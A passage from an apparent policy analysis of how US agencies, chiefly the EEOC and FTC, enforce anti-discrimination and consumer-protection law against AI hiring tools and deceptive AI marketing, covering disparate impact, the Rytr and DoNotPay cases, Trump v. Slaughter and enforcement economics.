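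Leaders who do not want to enforce a law can also reduce their agency's capacity to enforce it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, reports that the EEOC eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, who would analyze a hiring tool for unintentional discrimination. A future chair who wanted to bring unintentional discrimination cases would first have to rebuild that staff.

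### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The theory of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), not from the text of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because it thought Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer could still defend a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance.

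In 1978, the EEOC and three other agencies turned this ruling into instructions for employers, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, any selection method with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The four-fifths benchmark also comes from the guidelines.

The Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win in 1989. Workers at an Alaska salmon cannery had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, the Court held that workers must identify the specific practice that caused such a gap and prove that the employer's justification for it was inadequate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 instead requires employers to prove that a challenged practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It also added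 disparate impact to the text of Title VII. But Congress defined neither phrase, and the Trump administration now reads both very loosely.

### Closed charges and withdrawn guidelines

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of every law to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. He also told the EEOC's chair to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on the theory, according to National Law Review. A president can't repeal part of Title VII by executive order, but he can tell the officials who enforce it to prioritize other work.

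The EEOC then issued an internal memo on September 15. It gave staff until September 30 to close charges based solely on disparate impact and until October 31 to send the workers right-to-sue letters, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Agency leaders could approve limited exceptions. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, thought it reasonably certain that the EEOC would file no disparate impact lawsuits of its own.

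On October 20 a worker sued the EEOC after it closed her charge. Courts usually give agencies wide discretion over which individual cases to pursue. Her case is stronger than most because the EEOC stopped investigating a whole category of claims that Congress had written into the statute.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then supplied a legal argument for the policy. In June 2026, at the request of EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, it concluded that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) keeps disparate impact in name but treats it as a way to detect hidden intent. On this reading, a statistical gap matters only if it makes intentional discrimination significantly likely.

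The hotel chain's model would almost certainly be lawful under that standard. The chain would only have to show that scoring applicants was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and it would start with a presumption in its favor. It might not need a validation study. The applicant would need evidence of an alternative that reduced the gap and worked equally well. The retrained model without postal codes predicted guest reviews slightly less accurately, so it would probably fail this test.

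The government has begun removing the guidelines from its regulations. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal hiring, dropped its references to them in July 2026, though it still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related. The EEOC's agenda that month included a final rule to rescind the guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Until the EEOC publishes the final rule, the guidelines formally remain in its regulations.

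The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the statute. It guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that workers can still sue them for disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* also says that the opinion doesn't end this form of liability.

### Credit, housing and federal funding

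Disparate-impact claims are better protected in housing than in lending. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations, but tenants and home buyers could still sue without them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it. Lenders took the theory seriously largely because federal regulations recognized it. The CFPB began removing the theory from those regulations in November 2025. This may matter more to borrowers than HUD's change does to tenants.

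Disparate-impact liability is weakest in programs that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court barred private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI, so only agencies could enforce the regulations that prohibited it. The Justice Department rescinded its regulations in December 2025. The Education Department has separate regulations, but an April 2025 executive order discourages the department from enforcing them. If an AI-writing detector flags immigrant students' essays more often than other students' work, the students may have no federal remedy unless someone can show intentional discrimination.

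### Disparate impact and machine learning

In the iTutorGroup case, the alleged age cutoffs would have been good evidence of intent, because a person would have had to choose the ages. A machine learning model trained on past hires can disadvantage a group without anyone writing such a rule. Training gives weight to whatever predicts the earlier decisions, and if postal codes lower Black applicants' scores, the engineers may never have noticed. An investigator who reads their emails may find only messages about accuracy and deadlines. Even an employer that learns about the lower scores and keeps the model hasn't necessarily intended them, since courts distinguish between knowing about an effect and wanting it.

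Without disparate-impact claims, the EEOC could still pursue an employer that programmed its software to reject older women, but would have trouble pursuing one that bought a biased model in good faith. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, raised the growing use of AI in hiring when she objected to the EEOC's new enforcement plan.

The strongest argument against disparate impact is that it pushes employers to hire by race. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who lost their chance of promotion sued and won. The city had reason to fear a discrimination suit whatever it did. The office adds that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so the theory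 makes nearly every employer a potential defendant. It also argues that Title VII bans discrimination "because of" race, and that a neutral test does not treat anyone differently for that reason.

That textual argument was stronger before 1991, when Congress added disparate impact to the statute. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, but New Haven lost because it had no strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable, so employers already risk a lawsuit if they discard a fair test too readily. The pressure the law creates depends on the cost of defending a good test. A large employer can usually afford a validation study, but a small one may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring until the numbers look right.

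An AI vendor can train several models, compare their results and sell employers the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that predict well. Every applicant then faces the same criteria. The CFPB's examiners recommended a similar search to credit card lenders in January 2025. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could make the vendor's search unlawful. That position is difficult to reconcile with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, because identifying such an alternative requires comparing the groups' results.

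### Deception, unfairness and refunds

The FTC often does not have to prove intent, because a company can deceive its customers by mistake. To prove deception under Section 5, the agency need only show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, acknowledged in a comment to the agency that the FTC need not find a customer who was actually deceived.

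The test works well for exaggerated claims about AI products because the FTC can compare the advertisement with the company's evidence. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, lists recent FTC cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human lawyer, and Workado had overstated the accuracy of its AI-detection product.

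The FTC's unfairness authority can cover harm to people who never saw an advertisement. Suppose a tenant-screening company matches renters to criminal records by surname and birth year, and a woman loses an apartment because of a stranger's conviction. The company promised her nothing, but she suffered a substantial injury that she couldn't reasonably have avoided, because the landlord chose the company. If checking full birth dates would cost a few cents per renter, the benefits of the cheaper method would hardly outweigh the injury. If the court records contained no full birth dates and a better check cost $50, the FTC would have a much harder case.

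Proving either kind of violation often isn't enough to get people's money back. For decades, the FTC obtained refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion over deceptive loans. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, holding that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not repayment of customers' money.

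The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act. The agency can go directly to court if a company broke one of its specific consumer protection rules. Otherwise, the agency must first win an order in an in-house proceeding, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 chatbot subscriptions for $60 each by falsely claiming that the chatbot's legal advice is as good as a lawyer's. Before *AMG* in 2021, the FTC could have asked one judge to stop the claims and order $6 million in refunds. Now, if no specific rule applies, the FTC has to win two cases to get the refunds, and the company may keep the money if it reasonably believed a poor internal test. *AMG* therefore took away legal authority and increased the staff time needed to obtain refunds.

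Large awards are still possible under other laws. In its 2026 ruling on the FTC, discussed below, the Supreme Court cited a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon to show the agency's power. But that judgment and the other two the Court cited rested on statutes or rules more specific than Section 5, which may be the only law that a false claim about a chatbot violates.

### The Rytr order

The FTC has also taken conflicting positions on whether Section 5 covers tools that other people can misuse. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the feature could turn a few words into a detailed review containing facts the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and others tens of thousands. The agency accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, and separately of offering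 an unfair service. Rytr settled, and the order that became final in December 2024 barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, voted against the case. Ferguson argued that the mere possibility of fraud did not make a writing tool illegal, and that the majority's theory threatened honest developers. The dissenters also objected that the complaint had no evidence that false reviews reached consumers, so the FTC had not shown the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires. They thought the majority had ignored the tool's value to people who wanted help writing honest reviews.

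The dissenters were right about the evidence. The FTC should have traced some of the reviews to a website where shoppers could read them, even though a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews is very unlikely to be describing personal purchases. The dissenters' wider principle is less convincing for a feature that invents details, because an honest customer would have to delete them. It makes more sense for a general-purpose model, since any chatbot can write a fake review on request and the FTC can't reasonably treat every chatbot as unlawful for that reason. The agency could instead ask what a particular feature was built to do and whether the developer knew how customers were using it.

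In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman and no Democrats left on the commission, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal came after the commission's membership had changed, and it saved the agency little work because the case was already settled.

### The EEOC's quorum and voting rules

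The EEOC has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, Trump removed two Democratic commissioners, which left two members. A third, Brittany Panuccio, restored the quorum on October 27, 2025, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Scraps Internal Voting Procedures* (2026).

During those nine months, the EEOC could still bring ordinary lawsuits because rules adopted in January 2021 required commissioners to approve only some categories of litigation and let the general counsel file the rest. The EEOC says that it filed 94 merits suits in fiscal 2025, that only six were systemic, and that commissioners had approved all six before they lost the quorum. A case against an employer with a biased hiring tool would probably be systemic. The agency could issue its September memo on disparate impact without a quorum, so it could close disparate-impact charges while it could not approve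 a new systemic suit.

Once the commission could vote again, its Republican majority took more control over litigation and policy. On January 14, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 1 to end procedures that had let any commissioner call for public discussion of a proposed policy change. The chair now decides which matters the commission votes on without a public meeting. On January 22, the commission voted 2 to 1 to require commissioners' approval for nearly all lawsuits. Commissioners have five or seven days to vote, depending on the type of case, according to HR Dive. The general counsel can still act alone in a few situations, such as in recordkeeping suits or if the commission loses its quorum again.

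This is a large change in who decides whether to sue. Commissioners had approved only 157 of the 2,026 merits suits filed between 2009 and 2020, or about 8%, according to Reinhart's *EEOC Strengthens Litigation Authority, Rescinds Workplace Harassment Guidelines*. Lucas argued in the EEOC announcement that Title VII gives commissioners the power to sue, that they had essentially given it away more than 30 years earlier, and that voting would bring transparency. Her argument about the statute has merit. The old arrangement was also open to political influence, since presidents appoint the general counsel as well as the commissioners.

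The votes should not slow the agency much, because at 94 suits a year commissioners would consider fewer than two a week. The votes may have a greater effect on which cases attorneys prepare. A field attorney who might spend two years preparing a hiring case now knows that two politically appointed commissioners can block it, and may choose a different case from the start.

### Presidential control and agency independence

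For 90 years, the leading precedent on independent agencies was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's last two Democrats, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged none of the grounds in the law, and Slaughter sued.

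In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner whom the president had removed, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. He concluded that the FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its leaders. Roberts also argued that if an agency uses its power badly, voters should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out. He thought that officials protected from the president often become more dependent on Congress.

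Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that presidents already had plenty of influence. They could choose the FTC's chair, shape its budget and remove commissioners for misconduct, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next. Protection from removal, she argued, was meant to keep presidents from using an agency to punish enemies or reward allies. She also pointed out that rules requiring members from both parties mean little if a president can fire everyone from the other party.

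The FTC now has two commissioners, both Republicans, according to National Law Review. Even if commissioners had been protected from removal, a Republican majority could have set aside the Rytr order over Democratic objections. But the Rytr case shows why a minority is useful. Ferguson and Holyoak lost the vote in 2024 and published their reasons, and the agency adopted much the same position 15 months later. A president who removes the minority commissioners removes the people best placed to explain publicly why a case was weak or why dropping it was a mistake.

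The decision directly covers only the FTC, but it will probably let the president remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). EEOC commissioners already had weaker protection because Title VII does not explicitly limit their removal. Jocelyn Samuels, one of the two commissioners Trump removed, dropped her lawsuit after the ruling, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. The Supreme Court had already made the CFPB's director removable at will in 2020, and the other three enforcers belong to Cabinet departments. A president can therefore probably replace the leadership of all six agencies.

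Congress can still limit the president's control over agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote for some agency actions. On a commission divided between the parties, those actions would need a vote from the minority party. But if the minority party's seats were empty, the agency might be unable to act, and a president who wanted less enforcement would have no reason to fill them.

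### The FTC's proposed AI policy statement

Two days after the ruling, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement. The FTC reasoned that people expect an AI system to pursue accuracy or whatever objective they give it, so a company that steers the answers toward a different objective, such as an ideological one, is likely to deceive them unless it clearly discloses this. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*.

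The FTC then used this argument against state laws. It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and claimed that federal law overrides such a law "to the extent it conflicts". Suppose a state made the vendor in the hotel case reduce the racial gap, and the adjusted model became slightly less accurate. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor could be deceiving the hotel chain by obeying the state.

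The proposal is weak here because, by the FTC's own account, a company can avoid deception through disclosure. The vendor could satisfy both laws by adjusting its model as the state required and telling the hotel chain that it had done so. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC acknowledged that its statute does not expressly provide for overriding state law. A policy statement also creates no new legal obligations, and a court would have to decide whether any conflict existed.

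The narrower idea behind the statement is sound, since Section 5 could reasonably apply if a chatbot's maker promised neutral answers while secretly favoring one party's candidates. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical information. Sayyed also agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. But the earlier cases concerned specific claims about what a product could do, whereas the FTC would now infer a promise of accuracy from general marketing and decide which answers had broken it.

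Civil liberties groups objected to giving a government agency that role. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment, exceeds the FTC's authority, and uses vague terms that would let officials pressure developers informally. The ACLU (2026) called the attempt to override state law unprecedented and legally unsupported.

In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalled that the FTC refused in 2004 to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman at the time thought the public should judge the news behind the slogan. Fentonmiller also noted that the new proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. Ferguson had objected to a similar lack of evidence in the Rytr case.

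The proposal could affect what companies do even without a final statement or a court ruling. A developer that tests its model for racial gaps to comply with a state law now has to consider whether the FTC will treat correcting those gaps as deception. It may decide that testing less is safest, which would also leave investigators with fewer records.

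## Which cases agencies bring

An agency with a legal claim and the evidence for it still has to decide whether the case is worth its lawyers' time. The EEOC rarely sues. In fiscal 2025 it received 88,201 charges and filed 94 merits suits, or about one for every 938 charges. Only six of the 94 were systemic. It filed about 97 merits suits in fiscal 2026, according to a preliminary count by Littler (2026).

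| Fiscal year | Merits suits filed | Recovered through litigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86 | $52.2 million |
| 2018 | 199 | $53.6 million |
| 2020 | 93 | $106.2 million |
| 2022 | 91 | $39.7 million |
| 2023 | 143 | $22.6 million |
| 2024 | 111 | $40.4 million |
| 2025 | 94 | $26.6 million |

Measuring from the 2018 peak exaggerates the later decline, since the agency had filed only 86 suits in 2016. Recoveries don't follow filings closely because most suits end in a later year than they begin.

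The loss of lawyers could explain most of the recent drop in EEOC suits. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of field attorneys fell by 24% and the number of new suits by 34%. If suits had fallen only as fast as attorneys, the EEOC would have filed about 108 in 2025. But it filed only 91 in 2022, when it had 181 field attorneys, so staffing can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of cases also reflects what workers notice and what the agency's leaders want. Of the 94 suits, 64 involved a firing and 16 involved hiring. Race discrimination suits fell from 15 in 2024 to two in 2025, while religious discrimination suits rose from three to ten, according to Foley & Lardner's *The EEOC’s Annual Reports Reflect Its Priorities and Set Future Expectations*.

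The EEOC also seems to prefer cases it expects to win. It settled or won 109 of the 113 suits that ended in 2025, excluding those it dropped voluntarily. An agency that loses so rarely is probably turning down difficult cases with good claims. A case about a hiring model, with disputed statistics and an uncooperative vendor, would be one of those difficult cases.

### The deterrent effect of one suit per 938 charges

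The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person deciding whether to break a law compares the gain with the expected sanction, which is the sanction's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose an unlawful practice saves an employer $100,000 and leads to one charge, and the employer assumes a one-in-938 chance of a lawsuit. The practice pays unless the sanction exceeds about $94 million.

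No sanction for a single charge is close to that amount. The EEOC recovered less than a third of it from all 120 merits suits that ended in 2025. Title VII also caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per worker, even for the largest employers, and allows neither in a disparate-impact case.

This calculation greatly overstates the problem. A charge is only an allegation, and employers pay most of the money without being sued. In 2025, the EEOC recovered $528 million before litigation and roughly $27 million through litigation. Subtracting federal employees and people helped by lawsuits from the total number of people who received money leaves about 13,350 who shared the $528 million, an average of nearly $40,000 each.

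A better estimate divides all the money recovered from employers by the number of charges resolved. That comes to about $6,100 per charge, with $5,800 recovered before litigation and $300 from lawsuits. At that rate, a practice that saves an employer $100,000 stops being profitable once it leads to about 16 charges. Employers also have legal bills and may face private lawsuits, so the break-even number is probably lower.

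A manager at a large company who fires older workers could plausibly provoke 16 charges, while the hotel chain's scoring model might provoke none. The model kept 80 Black applicants from getting an interview, and if one in 100 such applicants filed a charge, the chain could expect to pay about $4,900. The EEOC's settlements may therefore deter discriminatory firings reasonably well but do little to deter biased hiring software.

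### Small settlements, systemic cases and test cases

An agency can use its lawyers to settle many individual charges, bring a few systemic cases, or bring a test case that resolves a legal question for everyone.

Small settlements are quick and carry little risk. If the hotel chain paid one rejected applicant $40,000, she would probably do better than as a member of a class of thousands. But the chain could keep using the same model unless the settlement required it to change, and the agency would then have to find the next applicant and start again.

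Systemic cases help more people but usually pay each of them less. According to the EEOC, the 13 systemic suits that ended in 2025 brought $10.8 million for about 2,270 people, or roughly $4,800 each. The other 107 suits brought about $15.8 million for 235 people, or about $67,000 each. Nine of every ten people who got money through EEOC litigation got it from systemic suits. None of the ten systemic settlements that the agency describes concerned software.

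The EEOC's age discrimination case against Enterprise, the car rental company, is an example of a strong hiring case. People aged 40 or over submitted about 15% of the applications for Enterprise's management trainee jobs but made up fewer than 3% of those hired. The EEOC found more than 125 witnesses who could testify about age-related comments or questions, and Enterprise settled for $1.8 million. The agency would have trouble finding such witnesses in a case about a scoring model, because the model's scores don't come with comments about age.

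A test case can have the widest effect. *Griggs* began with 13 workers at one power station and changed the law for every employer covered by Title VII. An agency can also support someone else's case by filing a friend-of-the-court brief, which costs far less than a trial. The EEOC filed one in 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday*, a private suit against a hiring-software vendor, and filed 14 in private suits in 2025. But a defeat also sets a precedent, so an agency that chooses a weak case can make the law worse for every later applicant.

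Systemic cases are more promising for hiring software than individual settlements or test cases. Few rejected applicants will know enough to seek a settlement. A test case could establish that the law applies to such tools, but someone would still have to prove that a particular tool violates it.

### The AT&T decree

The largest early success in US employment discrimination law began before the EEOC had the power to sue. In 1970, AT&T, then the country's largest private employer, asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to raise its rates. The EEOC asked the FCC to refuse because AT&T and its telephone companies discriminated against women and minorities. The rate case gave the EEOC leverage over AT&T that its own statute did not provide.

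In January 1973, AT&T signed a consent decree with the government, agreeing to pay about $15 million to some 15,000 workers and to give raises worth an estimated $23 million a year. It also accepted targets for moving women into better-paid jobs such as telephone installation, and men into jobs as operators. This single decree changed personnel policy at about two dozen telephone companies. AT&T missed many of its early targets, and the government had to negotiate a further agreement in 1975.

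The EEOC tried to repeat its success against AT&T the same year with charges against General Electric, Ford, General Motors and Sears. The first three eventually settled, though General Motors did not do so until 1983, when it agreed to a $42.5 million package. Sears fought the charges and won. AT&T had been unusually vulnerable to pressure because it needed the FCC to approve its prices. A software vendor that needs no such approval can hold out longer before settling.

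### The CRST case

*EEOC v. CRST* shows how much can be lost when a large case fails. In 2007 the EEOC sued CRST Van Expedited, a trucking company, over sexual harassment of its female drivers. During the lawsuit, the agency identified more than 250 women with possible claims. The trial court dismissed their claims at various stages. It dismissed the claims of 67 women because the EEOC had not investigated or tried to settle them before it sued. No court decided whether those 67 women had suffered harassment.

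The trial court ordered the EEOC to pay more than $4 million toward CRST's legal costs, about twice what the agency allocated for litigation support in 2025. The EEOC eventually settled one woman's claim for $50,000. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a company could recover its legal costs from the agency without winning on the merits. Later rulings reduced the award, but the agency still owed more than $1 million.

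The EEOC could have avoided much of this by investigating the women's claims before suing. A case about a scoring model is less vulnerable to the same objection because it concerns one model applied to every applicant rather than 250 separate accounts. The agency would still be wise to request the vendor's complete records during the investigation.

Two appeals courts made large cases somewhat easier for the EEOC in 2025. In a harassment suit, the court that had heard the CRST appeals held that the agency does not have to identify every victim in its complaint. Another court held that the EEOC may keep investigating a charge after it sends a right-to-sue letter and the worker sues. In that case, the agency wanted information about other employees at two nightclubs. An investigator could also keep seeking a hotel chain's applicant data after the first applicant has gone to court, if the agency's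 leaders want the investigation to continue.

### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against companies that sold online storefronts with promises of easy income from AI. Ascend Ecom, for example, allegedly took at least $25 million from customers, many of whom paid tens of thousands of dollars for a store. FTC staff called these three cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The other two were against Rytr and DoNotPay.

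The case against DoNotPay was the easier of the two. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and that it employed no attorneys. DoNotPay had also claimed that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The final order required the company to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such claims without evidence.

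The company's advertisements and its lack of test results were enough for the FTC's case, so the agency did not have to prove that the chatbot gave bad legal advice.

A case about the advice itself would have required much more work. If two lawyers had each reviewed 500 of the chatbot's conversations, spending half an hour on each one at $500 an hour, the review would have cost $250,000, more than DoNotPay paid. The FTC would also have needed to know which version of the model produced each answer and how often human lawyers make similar mistakes. It would then have had to show that the errors harmed customers.

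False advertising cases also attract less political opposition. All five commissioners voted for the DoNotPay case, and the order became final after the change of administration. The Rytr order, which two commissioners had opposed, lasted a year.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. The company may supply the deceptive marketing, sell an inherently deceptive product, or know or have reason to know that a customer will use its product unlawfully. A future case against an AI developer would probably rely on the third. Investigators would need evidence that the developer knew of the misuse, such as customer complaints or internal messages, which takes longer to gather than advertisements.

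The FTC has brought harder cases. In December 2023 it alleged that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, leading employees to wrongly treat customers as suspected shoplifters. The people affected had bought nothing from the system's maker. They were unusually likely to notice the problem, though, because a customer whom employees follow or search knows that something has gone wrong.

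### The FTC's AI cases since 2025

Most of the FTC's completed AI cases still concern false claims. DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that misrepresent them. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

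Some of these cases have little to do with AI. Cox Media Group and two other firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly chose advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the complaint, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists at a markup. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000. *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers Misled by Cash Advance* (2026) describes refunds that October to customers of Cleo AI, but that case concerned cash advances and subscriptions that were hard to cancel.

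The case against Air AI involved the technology more directly. The company said its conversational AI could replace customer service staff and help business owners make substantial sums. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports an $18 million judgment, part of which the agency suspended because the defendants could not pay.

When a company makes a specific promise about how its model behaves, the agency has a standard for testing the model. Workado, for example, advertised an AI-writing detector as nearly 99% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was no more accurate than a coin flip. An investigator can check a claim like that by giving the detector passages whose authors are known.

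But this approach rewards companies for vague advertising. If Workado had advertised its detector only as a "helpful tool for teachers", the FTC would have had a much weaker deception case, even though a student wrongly accused because of the detector would have been no better off.

The FTC's preference for false advertising cases is sensible in many ways. The storefront schemes took large sums from people who could not easily afford the loss, and the agency could stop them without hiring machine learning experts. But a long list of AI settlements can lead people to think the agency provides more oversight of AI systems than it does.

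### One vendor, thousands of employers

AI could make enforcement easier in one respect, because a vendor whose biased model serves a thousand employers could correct it for all of them after one case. A thousand biased managers would require a thousand investigations.

Suppose a vendor has 2,000 customers. A case against the vendor takes 6,000 staff hours and has a 50% chance of success, while a case against one employer takes 300 hours and has an 80% chance. With 6,000 hours, the agency could bring 20 employer cases and expect to win 16. If all 2,000 customers use the same model, the vendor case would correct the flaw at 1,000 employers on average. But if the vendor has customized its models and only 32 customers share the flaw, the average is 16, the same as from the employer cases.

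A shared flaw is therefore essential, but the law must also apply to the vendor. Whether Title VII covers a software company may depend on what the company does for its customers. If the EEOC can sue only the hotel chain, the settlement binds only that chain, although the vendor may choose to change its product for all its customers.

The employers' defenses must also be similar. A score might predict performance well for insurance clerks and badly for hotel clerks, so the same gap between groups could be lawful at one company and unlawful at another. The vendor must be able to change the model for all its customers at once. If employers choose their own pass marks or keep old versions, their decisions may stay flawed even after the vendor corrects the model. Customers could also leave for a rival whose model has the same flaw.

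The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements met most of these conditions. The Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory advertising, and Meta ran the system that decided which users saw each advertisement. Meta agreed to build a new system to reduce differences between the audience advertisers targeted and the audience that saw the advertisements. Suing landlords one at a time would have accomplished little, because they did not control the system.

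Hiring software usually meets fewer of the conditions, since employers choose their own criteria and make the final decisions. A vendor with thousands of customers also has more reason to fight a case than any one of them, because every customer could cite a win. The argument from vendor concentration is therefore strongest for standard products that the vendor runs itself, and weakest for models it adapts to each employer.

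### Effects on other firms

A case against one employer may change how others behave. The best evidence comes from workplace safety and pollution. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases about large penalties from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement.

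Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found a similar effect among pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). An additional fine against one mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from the other mills.

There is less evidence of this kind for discrimination law. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin compared lawsuits with government compliance reviews. Reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects on the employment of women and Black workers in management, perhaps because they changed how companies made decisions. But this finding covers only the workplaces under review, not how much their competitors changed.

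The safety and pollution results may not carry over to hiring software. A mill manager who reads about a fine knows that an inspector could test the river next month, but an employer with a biased scoring model may reasonably doubt that the EEOC will ever ask about it. The FTC may have more influence, since company lawyers study its settlements for guidance, as Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). But its reversal on Rytr gave those lawyers a reason to wait for the next election before advising clients to change a product.

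Firms can also draw the wrong lesson from a case. After the iTutorGroup settlement, an employer might stop asking for birth dates rather than test its software for age bias. That could hide the bias without removing it.

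## Remedies and follow-up after a settlement

Most successful cases against companies end in a consent order, a settlement whose terms an agency or court can enforce. The company usually does not admit guilt. An agency can use the order to make a company pay money, change a practice, delete data and the models trained on it, or stop using a technology for some years. It can also require regular reports and checks by an outside assessor.

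If the EEOC won its case against the hotel chain, even an order to delete the scoring model would do little good if the vendor trained a new one on the same hiring records. Someone would have to keep measuring whether the replacement selected people differently.

How long a company's compliance is monitored after a settlement depends on the agency. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and in privacy cases the company typically pays an assessor to report every two years. Settlements of EEOC lawsuits usually last only a few years, and the agency relies largely on the employer's own reports.

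### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements is the most detailed US example of an order to change how an algorithm behaves. Reporters had shown in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race. Later research, described by ProPublica, found that Facebook's own software also skewed who saw an advertisement based on the ad's image and text, even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

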